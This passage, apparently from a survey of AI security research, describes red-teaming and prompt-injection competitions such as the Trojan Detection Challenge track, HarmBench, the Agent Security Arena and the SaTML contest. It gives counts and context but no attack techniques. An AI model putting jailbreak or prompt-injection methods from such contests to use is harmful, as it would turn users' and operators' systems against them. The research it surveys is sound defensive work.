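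### Competitions and the papers that followed

The 2023 Trojan Detection Challenge at NeurIPS had a red-teaming track, in which entrants built automated methods for finding inputs that made language models behave harmfully. Several of the challenge's organisers published the benchmark HarmBench in February 2024, and JailbreakBench includes some test requests from the track. Most competition entries never became papers, so a count of papers would include these two benchmarks but miss those entries.

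Newer competitions, like the workshops, are about agents. In the Agent Security Arena, 23 teams built programs that attacked and defended each other in prompt injection scenarios without human help. The cloud company Lambda organised it with a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, and describes it in *ICLR 2026* (2026). All the programs ran on the same language model, so differences in the results came from the teams' instructions and code. However, a defence that works on this model may fail on another.

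The arena recorded more than 103,000 battles over 65 rounds and 31 scenarios. The 2024 SaTML contest recorded a similar number of chats, 137,063, and drew 163 teams. The number of teams is a better guide to how many different ideas a competition tested than the number of battles or chats, since programs can repeat the same attack thousands of times.

Lambda planned to present the findings at Agents in the Wild, and the 2024 schedule of Red Teaming GenAI also included time for competition results. Other competition results are presented elsewhere. "How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?" is based on a large public contest, but a title search for "jailbreak" would miss it. A June 2026 programme from Stanford (2026) lists Xiaohan Fu of the security company Gray Swan as the paper's presenter.
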